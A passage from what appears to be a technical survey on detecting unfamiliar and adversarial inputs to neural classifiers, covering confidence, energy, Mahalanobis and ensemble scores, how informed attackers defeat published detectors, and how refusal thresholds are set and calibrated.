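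An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. To measure their disagreement, we take the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$ of their average prediction and subtract the average of their individual entropies. If one network gives "cat" 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99, their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.693, while each network has an entropy of 0.056, so the disagreement is 0.637. If both networks give an even split, as they might for an ambiguous picture, the disagreement is zero.

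Finally, a *generative model* learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, without labels, and its score is the log-likelihood $\log q(x)$. (The perplexity of a text under a language model is a score of this type.)

The table applies all five scores to the two-input classifier. The features are the inputs themselves, and the generative model is exactly right. The ensemble has two members, whose logits for A are $u+0.3v$ and $u-0.3v$. Each member's logit for B is the negative of its logit for A.

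| Input | Top probability | Energy | Squared distance to nearest class | Ensemble disagreement | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$, centre of A | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| $(0, 0)$, between the classes | 0.50 | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | −3.8 |
| $(2, 10)$, far to one side | 0.98 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.50 | −52.5 |
| $(10, 0)$, far beyond A | 1.00 | 10.0 | 64 | 0 | −34.5 |

Top probability and energy flag only the point between the classes, and both give the point far beyond A the most ordinary score of all. Distance and likelihood flag the two remote points but would probably not flag the one between the classes, since about 14% of ordinary points lie at least that far from their own class's centre. The ensemble flags only the point where its two boundaries happen to diverge.

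### Features the classifier never learned

Distance does well in the table because the features there contain everything about the input. A real network keeps only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and their features overlapped heavily.

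The usual measure in this field is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary input is scored as more ordinary than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 100%, random guessing gives 50%, and anything below 50% means the score usually ranks the pair the wrong way round. The reported AUROC for the Mahalanobis score on the dogs was 53.7%.

Another problem with scores based on logits is that ordinary inputs can be ambiguous too. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the dataset's classes, and networks trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these. Across 14 such networks, thresholds that kept 95% of the ordinary pictures also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

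Disagreement between ensemble members becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows. With unlimited data, every member would converge on the same answers, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues observed this in a small Bayesian classifier, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it trained on more ordinary ones. They also found that larger networks and larger training sets help, but slowly.

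Likelihood is an unreliable score, although it seems to be the principled alternative. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that generative models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. One reason is that the most likely input need not be typical. Suppose the 3,072 values in a small colour picture follow independent normal distributions centred on mid-grey, each with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely picture is plain grey, with a log-likelihood about 1,536 higher than that of a typical sample, but no sample will look like it.

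A more accurate model of ordinary inputs doesn't necessarily make foreign ones easier to detect. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives 92%, because it scores smaller inputs as more ordinary, which is the best rule here. Finding that rule requires knowing where the foreign inputs will be, which nobody knows for unanticipated attacks.

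### Why confidence grows far from the data

The last row of the table describes most modern networks, not just linear ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon>0$, some multiple $\alpha x$ of the input gets a confidence of at least $1-\epsilon$. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It has four steps:

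1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are $f(x)=Vx+a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$.
2. Now move outwards from the origin along the ray $\alpha x$. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
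3. In that last region, logit $k$ equals $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose logit has the steepest slope. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. The confidence in $k^*$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{-\alpha\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}}}\;\longrightarrow\;1\quad\text{as }\alpha\to\infty$$

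The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, and these are negligibly rare unless two rows of $V$ are identical, which hardly ever happens in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, makes the confidence approach 1 more slowly but doesn't stop it, so no threshold below 1 can reject all of these inputs. In radial basis function networks, by contrast, all the logits approach zero far from the stored centres, and the probabilities become equal.

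Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to pictures. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues took random noise, scaled it up until the network was 99.9% confident, and then clipped it back to valid pixel values. For normally trained networks on four datasets, at least 98.7% of the clipped pictures still had a confidence above 95%. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had published "fooling images", which networks classify with high confidence even though people cannot recognise anything in them. Making such an image doesn't require a labelled original, so no norm-bounded threat model covers it.

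### Training for doubt on noise

Their remedy changes the training. For each batch of ordinary pictures, the network also receives an equal number of noise pictures $Z$, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random and then blurring the result. An extra term in the loss penalises confidence on them:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|w-Z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\,\log p_k(w)\Big]$$

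The penalty is smallest when all classes have equal probability. The search over $w$ finds *adversarial noise*, the nearby picture on which the network is most confident. The full method is ACET, and a simpler version, CEDA, leaves out the search and penalises confidence only on the noise itself. These are the average confidences of three networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test pictures | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
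|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 pictures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

CEDA is enough for ordinary noise, but it fails when someone searches near the noise for inputs that get high confidence. ACET still works against this search, even when the search takes 200 steps instead of the 40 used in training, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Neither method improves results on photographs of other objects, which resemble the training pictures far more than noise does.

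ACET lowers average confidence in the last row even though it never trains on attacked photographs. But its AUROC for telling attacked photographs from clean ones was only 51% on CIFAR-10 and 27% on CIFAR-100, and chance is 50%. It reached 78% on house numbers. Lower average confidence is therefore not enough to make a threshold work. The theorem also still applies, so the network still reaches 99.9% confidence when noise is multiplied by a large enough factor, although that factor is larger with ACET (a median of 45 instead of 8 on CIFAR-10).

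Li and colleagues found that training a model to be uncertain on real photographs instead of noise improved its detection of most unfamiliar objects, though not of handwritten digits. The training also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which the model should still recognise.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Adversarial examples might still have some property that a better score could detect. By 2017 several teams believed they had found such a property. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained parameters.

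Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit should lead the others, so a larger value produces more confident mistakes. An informed attacker adds a term that penalises detection. Since this attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, the fairest measure of protection is how much larger the change to the input has to be.

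| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for attacked images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant 40% false alarms | Always succeeded. Average change on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A separate network trained on attacked images | Caught 98% on MNIST, same failure on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded. Average change rose to 2.31 |
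| A network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | Average change rose from 0.169 to 0.227, still invisible |
| Minor principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | Left those components unchanged |
| Only the main principal components (MNIST) | No result given | Easier to fool than a normal convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% with 37% false alarms on MNIST, and did worse on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
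| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Found no difference | Not needed |
| Density of training features near the input | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Average change on MNIST rose to 3.81, starting to be visible |
| Disagreement when random units are off (dropout) | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time. Change five times larger on CIFAR-10, still invisible |
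| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No larger change needed |

Principal components are the directions in which a dataset varies, ordered from most variation to least. The minor components seemed to reveal attacks on MNIST only because the attacks had changed the border pixels, which are almost always black. Two other detectors resemble scores in the catalogue above. The density detector is similar to the Mahalanobis score, and it failed on CIFAR-10 because in 80% of cases the attacked picture looked more typical than the original, which counts against the idea that attacks look unusual.

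The dropout detector works much like an ensemble and was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Their first informed attack on it failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They succeeded when they averaged the attack's loss over several fixed patterns of switched-off units, so that the altered picture had to fool all of them. Hiding the trained parameters helped little, since an attacker who trained a copy on different data could fool the original detector 90% of the time, or 98% with changes 15% larger.

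Some later detectors that seemed to work may have depended on attackers stopping too early. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *ML-LOO* that the Mahalanobis score, the density detector and local intrinsic dimension (LID, which estimates how the features spread out around an input) all did poorly when the attacks varied in confidence. They suggest that such detectors recognise only adversarial examples close to the boundary between classes.

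### Recent tests under attack

The difference between ambiguity and distance also explains which scores catch an attacker who ignores them. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors on pictures altered only to fool the classifier. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, while PGD uses its whole budget to increase the loss. The AUROC for separating attacked pictures from clean ones was as follows:

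| Score | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 86.85% | 43.62% | 60.76% | 4.08% |
| Energy | 84.71% | 39.61% | 63.79% | 0.12% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.60% | 84.48% | 49.18% | 99.95% |

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score detects PGD almost perfectly but is useless against DeepFool, which moves the picture just over the decision boundary. Nearly every PGD picture looks more ordinary than a clean one when scored by top probability. Li and colleagues added the two scores to detect unfamiliar objects, but the sum did not consistently beat either score alone.

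An attacker who knows which score is used can also attack it directly. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make an unfamiliar picture look ordinary, so that the model answers when it should refuse, from attacks that make an ordinary picture look unfamiliar, so that the model refuses needlessly. Methods that resist one kind of attack often don't resist the other. ACET, for example, trains only against attempts to make noise look ordinary.

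The most recent figures come from Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. They attacked unfamiliar pictures to make them look like CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over six sets of such pictures, for three limits on the change to each pixel:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
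| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| PRO-fDBD | 74.9% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| ROSS-fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

At the largest limit, a top-probability threshold that keeps 95% of ordinary pictures accepts 99.99% of the attacked ones. The fDBD score estimates how far an input's features are from the boundaries between classes. PRO is designed to lower each input's score before using it, since the scores of unfamiliar inputs tend to fall more.

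ROSS, the same paper's own method, scores 25 noisy copies of the input, takes the median, and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little. Its results in the table are too favourable, because the attack followed the gradient of the underlying score and not that of ROSS. An informed attacker could average over noisy copies, as Carlini and Wagner averaged over dropout patterns. Even against the weaker attack, ROSS stays below 50% on CIFAR-100 at the largest limit.

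The Mahalanobis score also fails when an attacker targets it. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) attacked both ordinary and unfamiliar pictures with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. The score's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell from 88.5% to 4.3%. On an adversarially trained network it fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, so adversarial training helped but still left the score below the 50% expected from random guessing.

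Detectors built to withstand attack have often done much worse in later tests than first reported. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported that its method, ALOE, improved AUROC under attack by 58.4% on CIFAR-10, but it limited the attack's changes to 1/255. ALOE scored 16.1% in the test by Mirzaei and Mathis. *RODEO* (2025), which reports gains of up to 50% over earlier methods, scored 37.8% in the same test.

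Part of the gap comes from the choice of unfamiliar pictures. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), one adversarially trained network with a Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 94.3% against handwritten digits when both familiar and unfamiliar pictures were attacked, but only 10.8% against CIFAR-10 photographs. An average over easy and hard cases hides this difference, and the average in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also includes results without any attack.

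Mirzaei and Mathis's own detector, AROS, is the exception, with 80.1% under the same attack and 76.4% under a stronger adaptive one. It passes the features through a system of equations designed to pull a disturbed input back to a fixed point. If this works, the effects of small changes fade. But AROS could also be masking gradients, and planting known mistakes in the network would test for that better than running PGD for longer.

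Most of these tests check whether an unfamiliar picture can pass as ordinary. A defence against adversarial examples has to stop an attacker who alters an ordinary picture to change the model's answer while keeping the score normal. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports such an attack, designed for a detector that looks for inconsistent changes between a network's layers. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the detector's own robust accuracy was between 20.7% and 23.4%.

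## Setting the threshold

Whatever score a model uses, its designers must set a threshold below which the model refuses. The right threshold depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a mistake, which designers can decide for themselves, and on how often the model is wrong at each score, which they have to estimate from data.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs $d$. If the top class has a true probability of $p$ for a given input, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

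$$1-p>d,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p<1-d$$

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. With $d=0.1$, ten refusals are as bad as one mistake, and the threshold is 0.9. The model's confidence on the cat photograph from the start is 0.84, so answering has an expected loss of 0.16 and refusing has a loss of 0.1. The model should therefore refuse.

Many designers can't say how bad a refusal is compared with an error, so they can't minimise the combined harm of the two. They may instead cap the error rate among answered inputs and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of inputs they answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three aims lead to the same kind of rule, which refuses inputs whose chance of error exceeds some cut-off.

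The rule depends on the true probability that the answer is right, but a network outputs only its confidence. A model is *calibrated* if the two match, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. Doubling the logits of the cat photograph raised the model's confidence from 0.84 to 0.98. If the true probability was 0.84, the model now answers with an average loss of 0.16, when refusing would have limited the loss to 0.1.

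Miscalibration matters only when it moves an input across the threshold. With a refusal cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Moving the threshold can also correct a uniform error. If predictions must be right 90% of the time, and a model reaches that accuracy at a confidence of 0.97, its threshold should be 0.97. But no threshold can separate inputs that have the same confidence and very different chances of being classified correctly. Attacks create such inputs. Among pictures with a confidence of 0.99, a model may classify clean ones correctly almost always and attacked ones never.

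Setting a threshold is also harder when some errors are worse than others. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026), a study of network-intrusion detection, gives an example with three classes whose probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. Suppose refusing has a loss of 0.5, missing the second class has a loss of 3, and any other error has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then $0.40\times3+0.05=1.25$ for choosing the first class and 0.60 for choosing the second, so the model should refuse, but a threshold of 0.5 on the top probability would accept the first class.

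### Counting on held-out data

Because confidence is unreliable as a probability, designers usually set the threshold by counting refusals or errors on labelled clean inputs held out of training.

The simplest method fixes the share of correct answers that the model may lose. Stutz and colleagues allow 1%. With 1,000 held-out inputs that the model classifies correctly, the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's confidence in each input.
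2. Sort the confidences from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest, so that nine inputs fall below it.

If a new input is of the same kind as the held-out inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the enlarged ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is 10 in 1,001, just under 1%. This is an average over possible held-out sets. For any one set of 1,000, the true share of such inputs falling below the threshold will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

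The procedure needs no attacked inputs, but it limits only refusals, not mistakes. Stutz and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had an error rate of 8.3% on clean pictures without a threshold and 7.4% with one. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03, the network's error rate with the threshold was 100%. Allowing the models to refuse 2% or 5% of correct answers improved the results only slightly.

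A designer who wants to limit mistakes can use *selection with guaranteed risk*, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) introduced in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*:

1. Choose a maximum error rate, such as 1%, and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail.
2. Rank the held-out inputs by confidence and try a threshold in the middle of the ranking. Count the accepted inputs, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
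3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving the equation below.
4. If $b$ is below the maximum, try a lower threshold in order to answer more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the range that remains each time.

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors among $n$ accepted inputs if the true error rate is $b$. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$. For 1,000 accepted inputs and $\delta=0.05$, this gives a 95% confidence bound of about 0.3%. Ten errors would raise the bound to about 1.7%.

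These figures apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. A search tries several thresholds, and one might pass by luck, so the method divides $\delta$ by the number of steps. After a ten-step search, 1,000 accepted inputs without an error give a bound of 0.53%. The guarantee holds even if the score is not calibrated, but the model has to refuse more inputs if the score ranks them badly.

Geifman and El-Yaniv report that they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on CIFAR-10, with 99.9% probability, while classifying 78% of the images. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92%, within that limit. But the guarantee looks too strong for the data, because they had about 31 errors among some 3,900 accepted images, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5% at that confidence level.

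*Conformal calibration* produces a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For each of $n$ held-out inputs, the designer computes one minus the model's probability for the true class. To limit the share of sets that miss the true label to $\alpha$, the designer sets $q$ to the number in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the smallest, which is the 901st for $n=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The set for a new input contains every class for which the model's probability is at least $1-q$. In this example, the set will contain the true label with a probability of at least 90%.

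*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from a list of options, and turns these sets into a refusal rule by answering only when the set has exactly one label. If $q$ is 0.7, the cat photograph, at 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, gets the set {cat} and an answer, while a picture at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets {cat, dog} and a refusal. But the 90% guarantee covers all inputs together, so it may not hold for the answered ones alone. If half the sets have one label and all the misses fall in that half, 20% of the answers are wrong.

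### Where the guarantees stop

All of these guarantees depend on future inputs resembling the held-out ones, but in different ways. The fixed refusal share and conformal calibration require a new input to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds if the old and new inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Selection with guaranteed risk requires the model to be wrong on accepted future inputs at the same rate as on accepted inputs from the population that the held-out ones came from.

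An attacker breaks the assumption at these steps, because they choose an input after studying the model and can search for one whose confidence exceeds all 1,000 held-out values. The model could be wrong on every attacked input it accepts, even though the bound would still hold for ordinary inputs. Collecting a million held-out inputs would tighten the bound but would not extend it to attacks.

Santillana's results for malware illustrate the difference. After conformal calibration with a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the right label for between 89.5% and 93.5% of files in each of the next twelve weeks. They contained it for only 27% of the malware in a separate challenge set, almost none of which came from a known family.

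Software can check whether inputs have changed by trying to tell new ones from old ones. If it succeeds, the inputs have changed, but failure doesn't prove that they are the same. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that any guarantee for arbitrary changes requires either further assumptions or allowing the system to refuse some inputs.

### Whether thresholds transfer

A threshold without a guarantee might still work on new kinds of input. Santillana tested this by training a small network to recognise families of network attacks, leaving out one family at a time, and then counting how often the network refused traffic from the missing family. The table shows average refusal rates on two standard collections of traffic:

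| Threshold | UNSW-NB15 (nine families) | CIC-IDS2017 (seven families) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | about 0% |
| 0.99 | 97.3% | 17.8% |

On UNSW-NB15, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 cut the share of unseen attacks that the network assigned to the wrong attack family from 55.0% to 0.66%. On CIC-IDS2017, the network mostly labelled unseen attacks as normal traffic, with a median confidence of at least 0.999 for five of the seven families. Even within UNSW-NB15, a threshold of 0.5 caught 92.3% of one unseen family but only 2.8% of another. Santillana concludes that no portable threshold exists.

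The comparison gives two CIC-IDS2017 families with only one and five test examples the same weight in the average as families with thousands. Its refusal rates also cover only the missing families, so they don't show how much ordinary traffic a threshold of 0.99 would refuse. Setting a separate threshold for each collection to give a fixed refusal share would be a fairer test than using the same number for both. Thresholding probably still wouldn't work on CIC-IDS2017, where the median confidence on unseen port scans rounds to 1.000. Nobody designed these attacks to get past the threshold, so an attacker who knows about it should do better.

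Language models show the same problem. JEV, a commercial model that chooses among given options, can judge which of two AI answers is better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when JEV's confidence was 0.9 or more, it was wrong in 2.1% of judgments on the benchmark RewardBench and 6.5% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench figure comes from only nine errors in 138 judgments.

Saeed and colleagues ran a larger test with two sizes of the open model Qwen3. They set thresholds intended to keep errors among answered questions below 10%, using a binomial bound like the one above. They then tried nine changed environments, including new subjects, new answer options and different class frequencies. With three training runs per model this makes 27 tests, and the table counts those in which the error rate exceeded 10%:

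| Refusal rule | Smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) | Larger model (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, bounded threshold | 15 | 5 |
| Conformal sets with one label | 14 | 9 |
| Learned score, bounded threshold | 5 | 3 |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the best two. This probably helps because a top probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with two. The runs share test questions, so the 27 tests are not independent. Still, a threshold calibrated to keep errors below 10% often failed after ordinary changes, without any attacker.

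In some environments no threshold could have worked. The smaller model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial news into 20. Even among the 5% of decisions in which it was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model better at choosing which inputs to refuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found this with artificial data and with cancer images from a new hospital. The further the inputs moved from the training data, the worse the models became at refusing the difficult ones. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, brought confidence closer to accuracy but did not improve the models' choices of what to refuse.

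### Tuning on known attacks

Designers could instead set the threshold by testing it on attacks they already have. Suppose nearly all clean pictures have a confidence above 0.9 and a known attack produces mistakes with confidences between 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 then rejects every attacked picture and almost no clean ones. But the choice of 0.85 depends on the strength of this attack. Another attack that produces mistakes with a confidence of 0.95 gets through, so the designers are still relying on having anticipated the attack. A threshold set only on clean inputs avoids that reliance, although it offers no assurance about any attack.

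Saeed and colleagues saw something similar when they added distance from the training data to their learned score. They had fitted the score to ordinary data and two sample shifts, and it learned that predictions on distant inputs are usually wrong. This pattern held in only some of the new environments. Across three error targets and 81 tests with the larger model, adding distance raised the number of tests in which the error exceeded the target from 9 to 19.

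Real examples of a new attack help if the designers can get them. Santillana gave the network training examples from the missing attack family and trained it to give them low confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, average refusals of that family on UNSW-NB15 rose from 37.5% to 87.9%. Using known traffic with added random noise instead gave 35.4%, slightly worse than no treatment. This is evidence against one generic treatment on one dataset, and it suggests the gain came from training on the attack itself. On CIC-IDS2017, refusals stayed at zero even with real examples.

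### Separate and moving thresholds

A model may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.9 it is right 80% of the time when it answers "cat" and 97% of the time when it answers "dog". With $d=0.1$, the threshold should be above 0.9 for cats and below 0.9 for dogs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) reports a proof that for any refusal rate, some set of per-class thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold. Per-class thresholds also gave higher accuracy in the paper's experiments on classifying crops in aerial and radar images. However, the thresholds were chosen on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds to adjust.

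Setting a separate threshold for each class takes more data. If 1,000 accepted inputs without an error are spread evenly over ten classes, the upper bound on the error rate for each class is about 3%, ten times the overall bound. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that unlabelled examples are not enough to certify per-class thresholds after an unrestricted change in the inputs, so somebody has to label new ones. There are no examples to label for an attack nobody has seen. An attacker who can choose which wrong class the model predicts can also aim for the one with the lowest threshold.

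Thresholds can also vary with the input or over time. Saeed and colleagues matched each input to the most similar known environment and used that environment's threshold, or a stricter one if nothing matched. This made little difference. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better. On the larger model, 2 of 27 tests exceeded the 10% target instead of 6, but coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this only after looking at the results, so it needs a new test.

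Santillana tried correcting the intrusion detector's confidence each day with the previous day's labels. On a day of port scans, an attack family missing from the training data, the mean squared error of its attack probabilities fell only from 0.539 to 0.504. The detector's AUROC that day was 56%, barely better than guessing, so moving the threshold could not have helped much. Retraining on the previous day's traffic raised the AUROC to 80%.

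Attackers can manipulate a threshold that adjusts itself. If a system lowers its threshold whenever it refuses more than 1% of recent inputs, an attacker can send many strange inputs until the threshold is low enough for the system to accept the intended attack.

### Refusing very high logits

All the rules so far reject inputs with low scores. Some attacks push the score far above anything an ordinary input produces, but this doesn't show in the softmax confidence, which can't exceed 1. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) give an example in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. A network recognised a picture of an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99 and a top logit of about 20. It classified three altered versions as a radio, all with a confidence of 1 but top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000.

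They therefore add an upper limit for each class. From the top logits of correctly classified training pictures, they find the values below which a quarter and three quarters of them lie, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. The model refuses an input if its top logit exceeds

$$Q_3+k\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

With $k=3$, the limit wrongly rejected at most 0.07% of genuine pictures in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the two-input classifier used earlier to compare scores, ordinary points of class A have logits around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts the limit at about 6.7. The limit would reject the remote point $(10,0)$, which has a logit of 10, but not the equally unfamiliar point $(2,10)$, which has a logit of 2.

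Ozbulak and colleagues estimate that the method detects from 26% of adversarial examples on MNIST to 89% on ImageNet. They calculated these figures as the fraction of the logit range, from zero to the highest value their attacks reached, that lies above the limit. This differs from the fraction of attacks the limit would stop, since most attackers have no reason to push a logit to 4,000.

They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the limit can keep the logit below it while searching, and they recommend the method only as a first filter that takes little computation. The attacker can stay below the limit and still reach high confidence. The genuine fox picture had a top logit of about 20 and a runner-up of about 5, which was enough for a confidence of 0.99. An altered picture with similar logits would stay under the upper limit and exceed a confidence threshold of 0.9.

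## Regularising without naming an attack

Generic regularisers change how the network trains, which changes the scores that a threshold is applied to. In the table, $J$ is the training loss, $z(x)$ the logits for input $x$, $K$ the number of classes and $m$ the number of pictures in a training batch. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set penalty strengths.

| Method | What it adds or changes | Intended effect |
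|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Adds $\lambda\sum_j\theta_j^2$, summed over the parameters | Keeps the parameters small, which favours simpler functions |
| Dropout | Sets each hidden unit to zero with probability $q$ and divides the others by $1-q$ | Stops units from relying on particular other units |
| Label smoothing | Changes the target for class $k$ to $(1-\alpha)\mathbb{1}[k=y]+\alpha/K$ | Limits the gap between logits |
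| Logit squeezing | Adds $\beta\lVert Z\rVert_F$, the root of the summed squares of all logits in the batch | Limits the size of the logits |
| Clean logit pairing | Adds $\lambda\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\lVert z(x_i)-z(x_{i+m/2})\rVert_2^2$ | Makes the logits of randomly paired pictures similar |
| Gaussian noise | Trains on $x+\xi$, with $\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$ | Keeps the answer steady around each picture |
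| Mixup | Trains on $\mu x_i+(1-\mu)x_j$ and mixes the labels in the same proportion | Makes confidence change gradually between examples |
| Input-gradient penalty | Adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_xJ\rVert_2^2$ | Makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input |
| Lipschitz penalty | Adds $\lambda\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_2$, the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input | Limits how far any change to the input can move the logits |

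Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed logit squeezing and clean logit pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Clean pairing began as a control experiment for *adversarial* logit pairing, which penalises the distance between a picture's logits and those of an attacked copy. They wanted to know how much the attacked copies contributed. To their surprise, pairing random clean pictures, usually from different classes, also seemed to give high robustness on MNIST and house numbers. This was attractive because a penalty on the logits adds almost no training time, while adversarial training with $k$ attack steps takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training.

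### Weight decay and the scale of the logits

Some of these penalties can lower confidence without changing any decision. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* shows this for a ReLU network with $l$ layers and no bias terms, where multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^l$. If the weights of a four-layer network shrink by 10%, its logits shrink to 66% of their original size, and confidence in the cat photograph falls from 0.84 to 0.71.

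Scaling the logits alone stops no attack, so any real benefit must come from how the network trains under the penalty. When logits are small, even correctly classified pictures add to the loss, so every training picture influences the boundary, not just the hardest ones. In a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s, strong weight decay reduced the error rate under a fast gradient sign attack from 99% to 64%, but raised the error rate on clean digits from 1.6% to about 4%.

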